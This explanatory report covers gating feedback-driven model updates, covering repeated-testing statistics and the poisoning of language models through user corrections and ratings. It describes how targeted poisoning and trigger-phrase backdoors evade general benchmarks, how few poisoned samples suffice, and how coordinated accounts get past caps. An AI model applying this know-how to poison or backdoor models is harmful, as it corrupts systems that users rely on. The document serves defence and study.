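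Such a schedule is easy to get wrong. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that one obvious choice, giving test k the fraction 1/(2k log²(k + 1)) of the budget, adds up to 1.69 times the budget. With a 5% budget, the tests would be allotted about 8.5% in total.

An operator can also reuse a test's share of the budget after the gate approves an update. If the update is acceptable, the test made no error, so its share is available for later tests. If the update is unacceptable, the series already contains a false acceptance, and reusing the share cannot change that. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to medical software whose developer tests successive versions on one dataset and learns only whether each passed.

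In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, and the developer used each approval to look for changes that suited the 100 test cases. With a 10% chance of error at every test and no correction, the gate approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs of 50 tests. The tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), but the true AUC fell by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures kept the chance of any bad approval to 10%.

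In another simulation, most of the proposed updates were improvements. Splitting the budget equally led to two approved updates on average, while recycling it led to 4.5. Recycling procedures that also allowed for the similarity between successive models approved 5 and 5.5. The best of these ended with an AUC of 0.80, against 0.75 for the equal split. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care data, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then slowed. Recycling should therefore help most when good updates keep arriving.

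### Tests that can stop early

An ordinary test is valid only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance. An operator who checks after every 100 items and stops as soon as the candidate passes gives it many chances to pass within one test. An anytime-valid test has an error guarantee that holds whenever the operator stops.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple version based on betting. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money on the candidate, so its money grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if it was wrong. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

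If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the average amount of money cannot rise above 1. At most 5% of such games can reach 20, because if more did and stopped there, the average would be above 1. The chance of wrongly accepting the candidate is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks the running total.

PACE requires proof of a gain, but the method can be adapted to a tolerance m. Score each item x as −1, 0 or +1, as in the paired test, and after each one multiply the money by

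1 + λ(x + m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen beforehand. For a candidate that loses exactly m, the average of x + m is zero, so the bet is fair.

In the invented example, with λ at one sixth, half of harmless candidates would pass within about 2,700 items. But getting 80% of them to pass would take about 5,200 items, compared with 3,700 for a fixed-size test. If the company used only its existing 4,000 items, about 70% of harmless candidates would pass, compared with 83% under a fixed-size test. Early stopping is therefore most useful when each answer is expensive to score, for example because staff have to read it, and the company can supply extra items for close cases.

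ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that repeatedly edited their own instructions, using 40 problems to decide which edits to keep and another 120 to check those decisions. When no real gain was available, a simple rule that kept any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them brought no improvement. Under this rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. When the researcher planted one large improvement, PACE detected it with about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. An ordinary paired test also detected it, so the evidence against the simple rule is stronger than the evidence for choosing PACE over other careful tests.

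The 5% error rate applies to each candidate separately, so a gate that uses PACE every week still needs a limit on the total chance of error across all its tests. Dividing 5% equally among a year's 52 weekly tests would raise the target for each test from 20 to 1,040.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends anytime-valid testing to a batch of candidates. Its method, BranchCert, runs the candidates and the incumbent through the same random order of tasks and reuses the incumbent's answers in every comparison. It stops when it can identify a candidate that meets the requirements or rule out every candidate. The error budget covers all the rounds.

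In six experiments, Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions over eight rounds. To be accepted, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points on mathematics and lose no more than 2 on general knowledge. The researchers recorded every score and then replayed the decisions. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the scores on average, compared with 39.9% for a version that assumed the worst about every missing score. It made no wrong decisions in 384 replayed rounds, while a gate that used three mathematics tasks and three general knowledge tasks accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of those rounds.

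In a separate test on public benchmark results, BranchCert was wrong in 0.5% of its decisions with random question orders and 20.8% with a fixed order. An operator who always starts with the same questions therefore cannot rely on the guarantee.

BranchCert guarantees that an early decision agrees with the full set of scores on its chosen tasks, but a model fitted to those tasks could still do worse on others. Wang and colleagues checked for this with 500 new mathematics questions per experiment, on which the final versions scored 4.9 points higher on average than the originals.

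Sengupta's design is closer to a gate with a tolerance. It accepts a change only if the lower confidence limit on its effect, after a correction for how much the change alters the agent's own results, is no worse than a permitted loss. It logs each decision and the error budget used. Sengupta tested the rest of the system without the gate because the gate took too long. In these tests, a coding agent solved 28 of 52 software problems instead of 24 with one model, and 34 instead of 29 with another. The results don't measure how well the gate works.

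### How a test set wears out

A model can become fitted to test questions that never enter its training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model could be expected to label new examples correctly more than half the time. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The resulting model scored over 63% on the test set. Although the analyst had used the test set only to confirm choices, this favored attributes that happened to correlate with its labels.

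The gate in the invented example does something similar whenever it confirms an update. Users never see the test questions, but they correct a model that those questions helped to select. Engineers add to the problem if they adjust the training until a drop on refunds disappears, since they may have fixed the model's answers to only those 800 questions. Hamm and Zhang cite a prompt-optimisation method whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the reused questions than on new ones.

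Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns from the test data. It compares a model's training score with its test score. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the test score with random noise added, and the algorithm gives only a fixed number of these noisy scores. In the random-number experiment, this prevented the false improvement, although the researchers used less noise than their proof requires.

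*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same principle to machine learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only when that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team cannot learn from small fluctuations. Because each new score must beat the last by that margin, the algorithm can publish only a limited number of them.

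Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n). The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them, which produces a high score without knowledge of the subject. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

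Reuse in practice is often less harmful than these attacks. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality competition, the differences between the public scores and the scores on 8,400 private items were small enough to be explained by chance. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. An operator should therefore measure how much reuse has biased a test set's scores before assuming they are unreliable.

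### REUSE and the number of possible histories

If developers learn only whether each update passed, the operator can calculate how strict each test must be for a full guarantee. After 52 tests there are 2^52 possible sequences of passes and failures. The developers' next candidate depends on the test data only through this sequence, so for any one sequence an ordinary test of the candidate is valid. Dividing the error budget among all the sequences therefore preserves the guarantee whatever the developers do with the results. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives the error rate allowed for each of H tests as δ/2^H, where δ is the total budget, compared with δ/H if the developers learn nothing.

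The table shows what this means for the invented company, with a 1-point tolerance and 80% power.

| How the company uses the 5% | Permitted error at week 52 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full 5% at every test | 5% | 3,700 |
| Equal split over 52 tests | 0.096% | 9,300 |
| Open-ended schedule | 0.0018% | 14,800 |
| Equal split over all pass-or-fail sequences | About 1 in 10^17 | 52,000 |

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, reduce this cost when acceptances are rare. Their method, REUSE, returns only the gate's decision. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, it permits each candidate an error of

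δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

where α is the total budget and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) spread the budget over rounds and numbers of acceptances. The powers of K allow for the choice of candidate in each round. With a 5% budget, the formula ensures a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a true improvement.

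Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether accepted changes were real improvements. The table gives results for 30 runs with 2,000 reused test items.

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, all runs | True gain, points |
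|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Equal split of the 5% | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE did better than the equal split because it uses more of the budget early, when large gains are available. Each candidate in the first round gets a 0.16% share, about 50 times as much as under the equal split. With 10,000 items, the gap nearly closed, with REUSE gaining 7.19 points and the equal split 6.90.

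These results support pass-or-fail feedback and careful budgeting. They are weaker evidence that an operator needs to count histories, because the equal split ignores histories and still made no false acceptances. Accepting the highest score made 75 false acceptances but ended with about the same gain as REUSE, so those errors did little lasting harm to average accuracy. They could do more harm to accuracy on a single slice of the data, such as refunds.

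PACE, BranchCert, Sengupta's gate and REUSE deal with changes that an AI system proposes, usually to itself, and none of their experiments used corrections from customers. The arithmetic of repeated testing is the same whoever proposes the update, but customer corrections may be quite different in how often they are harmful and how quickly they become fitted to the test.

The invented company also accepts updates far more often than the program in the REUSE experiment did. If it had accepted 40 of its first 51 candidates, there would be about 48 billion possible histories with that many acceptances, and REUSE would need more than 50,000 items in week 52. With only three acceptances, it would still need more than 30,000. The company has 4,000 items, so it cannot get a full guarantee for every weekly decision and has to limit the wear on its test set in other ways.

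### Pass-or-fail results, rotation and a sealed set

The company can start by telling the engineers who prepare the updates only whether each candidate passed. Reporting a separate pass or fail for each of the four slices would allow up to 16 possible outcomes a week instead of two. The engineers need to know what went wrong, so they should have a separate development set whose questions and scores they can study freely. If someone reads a failed question from the gate's set to diagnose a fault, the company should retire that question.

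It can also rotate the test items, for example by replacing the oldest 1,000 every quarter, so that it uses no question to judge updates for more than a year. It then has to test the incumbent and the anchor on the new questions too. Hamm and Zhang's guarantee for a reused set requires replacing the whole set after a fixed number of acceptances. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes software that raises an alarm when developers have used a test set too many times for it to be used to judge the next model.

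Rotation needs more care if a test accumulates evidence over several weeks. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) restarts the test whenever the items change and gives each version of the benchmark its own share of the error budget. The test is less able to detect differences just after a restart because it has discarded the earlier evidence.

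A second test set that the weekly gate never uses shows whether repeated use has made the first unreliable. The company could use it once a quarter to compare the current version with the anchor. A year's four pass-or-fail results can occur in only 16 sequences, so each test can have a 0.31% chance of error even under the worst-case assumption. With a 2-point cap on cumulative degradation and 10% of answers differing between the versions, about 3,200 items would give 80% power, far fewer than the 52,000 needed for weekly decisions.

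Someone outside the training team can also compare the losses on the two sets. With 4,000 items in each, a gap of more than about 1.4 points would be hard to explain by chance. If the model has lost much more on the sealed set, the company should replace the weekly questions and stop relying on their scores. Once engineers use results from the sealed set to choose between repairs, its scores begin to become unreliable too, and the company needs a new sealed set.

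## What poisoned feedback a degradation test catches and misses

So far, the harmful corrections in the invented example have been accidental. Someone who deliberately poisons feedback can choose which answers to damage, including ones the company's tests hardly cover.

### Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's performance broadly, while targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. Some targeted attacks create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

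*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures attackers use to judge their work. One is "clean performance", which means the poisoned model should do as well as the original on ordinary inputs, so that nobody becomes suspicious. A good score on a general test is therefore weak evidence against targeted poisoning, because a competent attacker will have tried to preserve that score.

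Suppose someone in the invented example wants the support assistant to promise refunds on opened headphones, which company policy forbids. They submit 100 corrections saying that such refunds are allowed. The frozen test set has two questions about this. If the candidate gets both wrong and otherwise matches the incumbent, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points overall and by 0.25 points on the refunds slice. In a typical week the gate passes candidates with a net loss of up to 14 answers overall and four or five on refunds, so it would accept this one.

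A bigger test set with the same mix of items would not help. With 40,000 items, about 20 would concern opened headphones, and getting them all wrong would lower the score by only 0.05 points, well within the 1-point tolerance.

That tolerance treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but an attacker will pick the ones that benefit them. Ten wrong answers a week about who may reset an account password could do more damage than 200 about delivery times.

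### Reject On Negative Impact

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied both kinds of poisoning in SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from its users' mail. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the scores of the words in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers considered an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail, so an attacker could add to the training data just by sending spam.

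An indiscriminate attack on a spam filter used spam full of ordinary vocabulary, which taught the filter to treat everyday words as signs of spam. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

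In the targeted attack, the attacker tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targeted messages.

As a defence, the researchers proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures the harm that each message does before letting it into the training data. For a new message q, the procedure is:

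1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus q.
3. Count how many validation messages each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five results, and average the loss.
5. Leave q out of training if the average loss exceeds a threshold.

The average loss is

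L(q) = (1/5) Σ [C_i(T_i) − C_i(T_i + q)]

where T_i is the training sample in draw i, and C_i is the number of validation messages that a filter trained on that sample gets right.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the indiscriminate attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those values, such as 5.6, caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam.

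The separation is impressive, but the researchers call the experiment preliminary. They also found the gap using the same messages that a threshold would have to separate. An attacker who knew the threshold could try sending more messages that each did less harm.

Even harmless spam could reduce correct classifications by 4.4, probably because the training sample was so small. Each message joined only 20 others, so it had a large influence on the filter. One correction among thousands will usually change a language model's score by much less than the sampling error, and testing each one would take a separate training run. An operator can apply RONI with fewer runs by training with and without a whole group of corrections, such as all those about refunds.

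RONI failed against the targeted attack because the attack messages did no more measurable damage than ordinary spam. They were meant to affect the filtering of an email that had not yet arrived, and the validation messages might contain nothing like it. The frozen test set has the same weakness when it contains only two questions about opened headphones.

The attack did leave traces in the filter's word scores, which someone who compared the right words would have noticed. When Nelson and colleagues compared the scores before and after training, those of words in the attack messages had typically risen sharply, while those of other words had fallen slightly. An operator can look for a similar change in a language model by comparing its answers before and after an update on the subjects that users' corrections mention.

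### What ratings alone can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who can only write prompts and rate the replies can change what a model presents as fact. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, so an operator might expect the ratings to affect little more than tone.

The team, based mainly at MIT, worked with two open-weight models of 7 billion parameters and reports its main results for one, Zephyr-7B-beta. In a typical run, the researchers trained the model on 2,000 simulated ratings. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. After training, the researchers asked plain questions about the poisoned subjects, without repeating the attack's wording, and had the model choose between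 a sound answer and a poisoned one.

The model chose false claims about invented animals 65% of the time, up from 5%. It chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. In a programming task, it chose code that skipped a standard security check 53% of the time.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings.

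Scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, stayed around 60% in the invented-animal experiment and rose by about 2 points in the financial news experiment. TinyMMLU has only about 100 questions, so its standard error is close to 5 points. The result shows that poisoning did not cause a collapse, but the exam could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model still produced the insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming answers. But on invented animals and financial news, it went back to its original answers after training on up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than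 to replace its knowledge.

The effect also shrank under a second training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The poisoned content appeared only about 11% of the time in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, though the researchers describe the results as comparable. KTO's 65% therefore cannot be used as a general estimate of the effect of poisoned ratings.

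Customers mostly ask open-ended questions, so these weaker results are closer to what ratings alone would do to a support assistant. But the invented company also trains on answers that users have rewritten. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, and the model then repeated them in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open-ended ones. This suggests that rewritten answers need stricter checks than ratings do.

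A multiple-choice question can show that a false answer has become more likely before the model starts to write that answer unprompted. A gate that includes some multiple-choice questions could therefore detect poisoning earlier than one that scores only written replies.

### Numbers and shares

Honest feedback may not dilute the poison as the service grows. The best evidence for this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

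The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from user corrections. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In their fitted curves, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with log(log n), where n is the size of the training set. They warn that other curves could fit about as well, but any plausible one would be nearly flat.

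Souly and colleagues also checked whether ordinary benchmarks would have revealed the poisoning. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they poisoned late in its initial training, scores on eight benchmarks changed by at most 1 point. The fine-tuning results are a bigger problem for a gate. The next table compares Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning with two versions fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each, one with no poisoned examples and one with 100. Each test had 100 questions.

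| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but outscored the clean version on all three tests. The researchers suggest that it scored higher because its training data was more varied, and that both versions' scores dropped partly because the models had difficulty with the multiple-choice format. A gate that picked the version with the higher general score would have released the poisoned one.

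Broad damage does depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, explain why. Suppose that a model has reached the weights that minimise its error on clean data. A small share ε of poison moves the best weights by a distance roughly proportional to ε. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the error grows with the square of that distance:

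Δ ≈ c · ε²

where Δ is the increase in error on clean data and c is a constant. This holds when the error varies smoothly with ε. In the team's own training runs, the damage followed a power law with an exponent that was not a whole number. Their theory shows that the exponent can fall below 2 when rare examples carry much of the information in the training data.

If a training set grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000 while the number of poisoned examples stays at 100, the poisoned share falls from 10% to 0.1%. Under the square law, the broad damage would shrink by a factor of 10,000, but in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the targeted effect hardly shrank. More honest data can therefore make targeted poisoning harder to detect in a general score without making it less effective.

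In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The order of the data and the amount of clean training afterwards also made a difference. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. It is not known whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples.

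In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence to 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that the model would insert chosen content, such as the name of a country, whenever it did one kind of writing task, even without a trigger phrase. On the main task, the attack succeeded 39% of the time on average across all the settings they tried, and more than 70% of the time in at least one setting for 11 of the 12 models. The content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers on other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by 1 point on average.

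Model size did not predict whether poisoning succeeded, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings. But the experiments kept the amount of clean data fixed, so they did not test whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as the clean data grows.

In *PoisonForge*, the average success rate of poisoning was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model, but only 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. They attribute the difference to dilution of the poison's effect across more weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, and Souly and colleagues found that lower rates make poisoning harder. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that full training is safe.

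The evidence conflicts on whether later clean training removes the poison. Souly and colleagues found that enough clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Around 100 examples that directly taught the correct behaviour also weakened a backdoor considerably. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies models that reason step by step, reports that the attack's success rate fell only from 81% to 80% after further clean fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clean preference training suppressed earlier poison, but poisoned contributions that looked negligible at each training stage could succeed together.

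For the invented company, a rule that no more than 1% of a batch may be suspicious would be a poor safeguard, because it would allow 20 poisoned corrections in a batch of 2,000 and 200 in a batch of 20,000. The company should count how many corrections support the same claim across weeks. If it trains each candidate from the anchor on all the corrections accepted so far, ten poisoned corrections a week become 100 in the training data after ten weeks. Limiting each account's contributions would slow this down, but the gate also has to check what the corrections teach the model.

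### Testing a batch on its own topics

A batch of corrections offers clues about where to look for damage. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues mathematically that a small set of poisoned examples can succeed only if some of them share a pattern that pushes the model towards the same behaviour. If the pattern is a visible topic or claim, the operator can find it and test it. The invented company could do this as follows:

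1. Group the week's corrections by topic and by the claim they make, and select every group of ten or more.
2. Write about 40 new questions for each group. Keep some in the customers' exact wording, reword others, and make some multiple-choice.
3. Ask staff to state the right answer from company policy, without looking at the corrections.
4. Put the questions to both the incumbent and the candidate.
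5. Read the answers that changed. If too many have become wrong, remove the group from the batch, train a new candidate and run the whole gate on it.

The minimum of ten is based on the number of poisoned examples in *PoisonForge*. It is a starting point, because no experiment has established a safe number for this company.

Step 3 is essential because good corrections also change the model's answers on their topic. Comparing answers from before and after an update shows that the model has learned something, but telling whether what it learned is true requires checking the new answers against the company's policy.

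Topic tests can be small because targeted poisoning has a large effect on its target. Suppose that an ordinary update makes 3% of answers on a topic newly wrong, and that the company investigates when at least five of the 40 answers become wrong. If the answers change independently, the chances of an investigation are:

| Share of the topic's answers that the update makes wrong | Chance of an investigation |
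|---|---|
| 3%, an ordinary update | 0.7% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 30% | 99.7% |

The test would usually miss a poisoned group that made only 10% of answers wrong. It would almost always detect effects as large as those in the multiple-choice experiments by Hillel and colleagues. With 50 groups a week, it would raise a false alarm about once every three weeks, which is acceptable if an alarm leads to a review of one group.

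The next table applies the procedure to the 100 corrections about opened headphones. All figures are invented.

| Test | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set, 4,000 items | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Refunds slice, 800 items | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Opened headphones, 40 new questions | 38 right | 14 right |

The general tests show no problem, but the topic test shows that the assistant now gives the wrong policy in most cases. The company can withhold the headphone corrections and keep the rest of the week's work. Because the company writes new questions every week, these tests also don't become less reliable through reuse, as a frozen test set does.

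The main burden is labour, since 50 groups would require 2,000 questions a week. A language model can draft the questions and compare the answers with a policy statement written by staff. Hillel and colleagues used a model to grade open-ended answers and report that its final verdicts agreed with human judgement in every case they reviewed. They had first used answers it graded inconsistently to refine its instructions, so a company would need to check its own grader in the same way.

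### Stricter limits for sensitive topics

Five new errors in 40 is too lenient a limit for questions about password resets or access to another customer's account. The company could investigate after a single new error, but an ordinary update would then cause an alarm on about 70% of such topics. Automatically blocking updates after each alarm would stop nearly all learning on these topics. It is more practical to have a person read the one or two changed answers, and the company can block the update if any of them would let someone into someone else's account.

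For these topics the company can also require staff to approve each correction before training. Reviewing all feedback this way would be expensive, but reviewing a small part of it is manageable. But approval should not replace the test, because poisoned data can look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the most effective data filter lowered a targeted attack's average success rate only from 56% to 48%. Models trained on clean data showed the targeted behaviour less than 1% of the time.

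The sensitive tests should run every week, even when no correction mentions their subjects. According to *PoisonForge*, *Thought-Transfer* shows that harmful reasoning patterns can carry over from one kind of task to an unrelated kind. A batch that appears to be about deliveries could in principle affect answers about accounts, and a test based only on the batch's visible topics would miss that effect.

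### Evidence for topic tests

Studies of targeted poisoning indirectly support testing by topic. Hillel and colleagues detected false beliefs by asking about the poisoned subjects, while the general exam revealed almost no sign of them. In *PoisonForge*, tests of the affected writing task revealed the inserted content, but tests of other tasks did not. The document classifier SIFT had an actual gate, which blocked the candidate trained on mislabelled Business articles.

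In all three cases, the researchers knew which topic to test. An operator has to infer it from a mixed batch, and these experiments did not measure how often that would work. The test of SIFT's gate also used far more poison than a careful attacker would need. These results are good evidence that a test on the right topic can reveal targeted poisoning, but much weaker evidence that an operator will find the right topic.

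Backdoors are the hardest case because a test question on the right topic may still lack the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models with phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. Rewording every question could therefore remove the phrase that causes the bad behaviour, so some test questions should keep the customers' exact wording. These would catch a trigger that appears in the submitted prompts if the company includes the prompts that contain it.

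The company can measure its detection rate by planting poison in a copy of the model that never serves customers. One employee adds false corrections without telling the testers the topic, and the testers run the usual procedure. Repeating this with 10, 30 and 100 corrections would show how small an attack the test can detect, at least for the kinds of poison the employee thinks to try.

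## Limiting the influence of coordinated accounts

Some poisoned corrections will pass every test the hypothetical company runs, so the company also has to limit who can change the model and by how much. One attacker can open many accounts, so a limit on each account is less effective when new accounts are easy to open. Most limits also reduce the influence of honest users who are in small groups or have unusual needs.

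### Caps per account

If an attack needs P poisoned examples and each account may contribute at most c, the attacker needs P / c accounts, rounded up. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 or fewer poisoned examples had a clear effect. Suppose that making the invented assistant promise refunds on opened headphones takes about 100 false corrections. One account could send them all if there were no cap, but with a cap of five per account, the attacker would need about 20 accounts.

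The cap makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If anyone with an email address can open an account, 20 accounts cost almost nothing. If the company accepts corrections only from customers who have paid for an order of at least $30, 20 accounts cost at least $600, minus any refunds. The attack may also need fewer than the estimated 100 examples. In *PoisonForge*, ten were often enough, and two accounts could supply those.

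Corrections can accumulate in the training data, so an account with a weekly cap of five can still supply 100 in 20 weeks. A better rule is to limit each account to five corrections on any one claim, counting every correction the company still keeps. This still lets a helpful customer correct many different answers.

A flat cap on each customer's corrections mainly disadvantages small groups. Suppose that 60 of the invented company's 2,000 weekly corrections are in Polish, and that four bilingual customers write 15 each. A cap of five a week would discard two-thirds of the Polish corrections, but very few of the English ones if those come from 1,500 people.

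### Track records, agreement and delay

The next table shows what other controls would add to a cap of five corrections per claim in the invented scenario. The attack still needs 100 examples.

| Added control | Colluding accounts needed | Honest users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Small groups in which a few people write most of the corrections |
| Corrections count for a fifth until staff have verified ten from that account | 100 new accounts, or 20 that first send ten good corrections each | Newcomers, and people writing in languages the staff cannot read |
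| Three accounts must agree | 20 | Customers with rare problems |
| Thirty accounts must agree | 30 | Any group with fewer than 30 members |
| Corrections wait four weeks | 20, kept open for four weeks | Anyone affected by a new fault |

Weighting updates by each account's track record makes an attacker either open more accounts or do useful work first. The evidence for this weighting is mixed. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) combines reputation scores with a statistical search for unusual updates and incentives for honest behaviour. Backdoors succeeded 1.1% to 11% of the time under this system and up to 76% under earlier defences. The tests covered only image classification, and the combined result doesn't show how much the reputation scores contributed.

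FoolsGold, an older method, compares the updates that devices have sent over many rounds and gives less weight to devices whose updates are similar, because fake accounts run by one attacker tend to behave alike. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found it unreliable, as it did poorly against a few attackers, improved as their number grew, and then got worse again. Honest users can also send similar updates. If the invented company changes its refund period, hundreds of customers may send the same correction in a week, and FoolsGold would give their updates less weight.

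Requiring agreement between users relies on the opposite assumption, that similar corrections support each other. It stops a lone user with a mistaken belief, but an attacker who already has 20 accounts because of the cap can easily make three of them agree. If the requirement is raised to 30, the attacker needs only ten more accounts. Even a requirement of three takes three months on average to meet if one customer a month corrects an answer about a rarely sold product. The company can avoid this delay by letting a staff member approve a correction instead of waiting for other customers to agree.

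The accounts also have to be independent, which is hard to establish. A shared payment card or sign-up date suggests a connection, but the lack of one proves little. Mouri and colleagues simulated compromised devices that had the same goal but never communicated, as might happen if malware infected many phones, and found that they did serious damage. An operator who looks only for signs of coordination would miss such devices.

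A delay before training gives staff time to notice, for example, that 20 accounts opened in the same week all make the same claim about headphones, and to remove their corrections. It doesn't increase the number of accounts an attacker needs, and customers keep getting wrong answers until valid corrections are used. An outdated answer that misleads 100 customers a week will mislead 400 more during a four-week delay, so staff need a way to approve urgent corrections immediately.

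### Limits on weight updates

In federated learning, a cap on the number of weight updates doesn't limit their size. If a server averages the updates from 1,000 devices equally, one device can replace the shared model with its own version by multiplying its change by 1,000.

Norm clipping prevents this by shrinking any update that is longer than a limit M:

clipped update = u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M)

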